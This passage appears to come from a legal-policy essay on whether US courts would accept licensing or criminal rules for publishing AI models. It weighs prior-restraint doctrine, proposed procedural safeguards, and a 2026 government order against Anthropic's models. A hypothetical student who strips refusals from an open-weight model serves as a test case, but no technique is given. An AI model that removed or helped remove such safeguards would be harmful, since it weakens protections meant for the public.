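Requiring permission before publication raises a further problem. Courts are especially suspicious of such "prior restraints", because an official can silence somebody before any judge has found that they did anything wrong, and can do so merely by not answering. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds. An outright ban on publishing particular research would survive only if the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They put a licence for releasing models in a second, more tolerated category of administrative schemes, and expect courts to allow it if the procedure is fair. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, and he and Mark openly favour restricting dangerous models.)

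Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licensing regime is prudent, because one adverse court ruling could end a regime that lacks them. Mark and Scher think a model licence needs clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for licensing films.

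*Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the American government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models "a prior restraint or a licensing system" and complained that the public knew neither the specific threat nor the legal authority. SAN reports that a company that lost access has sued. The case might produce a useful ruling, though it concerns access to a closed model rather than the publication of weights.

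Suppose a student removes the refusals from an open-weight model and wants to post the result. Under a licence with Mark and Scher's safeguards, she could read in advance what result her model had to reach. The agency might have 14 days to decide, and if it refused, it would have to persuade a judge that her copy was dangerous enough to suppress. The agency ought to lose if the model is small and knows little about pathogens. It might win if the model is very capable, but it would have to explain what suppressing her copy would achieve if thousands of people had already posted similar ones.

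These safeguards are manageable for a few dozen original models a year, but much less so for fine-tunes. Hugging Face gains about 2,700 openly labelled models each year. If all their uploaders applied and the agency refused one in ten, it would have about 270 court cases a year, each needing expert evidence about a model that someone could recreate in ten minutes.

A criminal offence would let the student publish without asking permission, at her own risk. A prosecutor would then have to prove her guilt in an ordinary trial, and no official could stop her from publishing by failing to act on an application. The offence could still raise a First Amendment question, because punishing speech after publication also restricts it. But the defenders of SB 1047 point out that the Supreme Court has long allowed restrictions on speech that is integral to a crime or that materially helps foreign terrorists.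 An offence limited to people who knowingly help a criminal would therefore be the easiest to defend in court, but it would not cover the student unless she knew what one of her users was planning.
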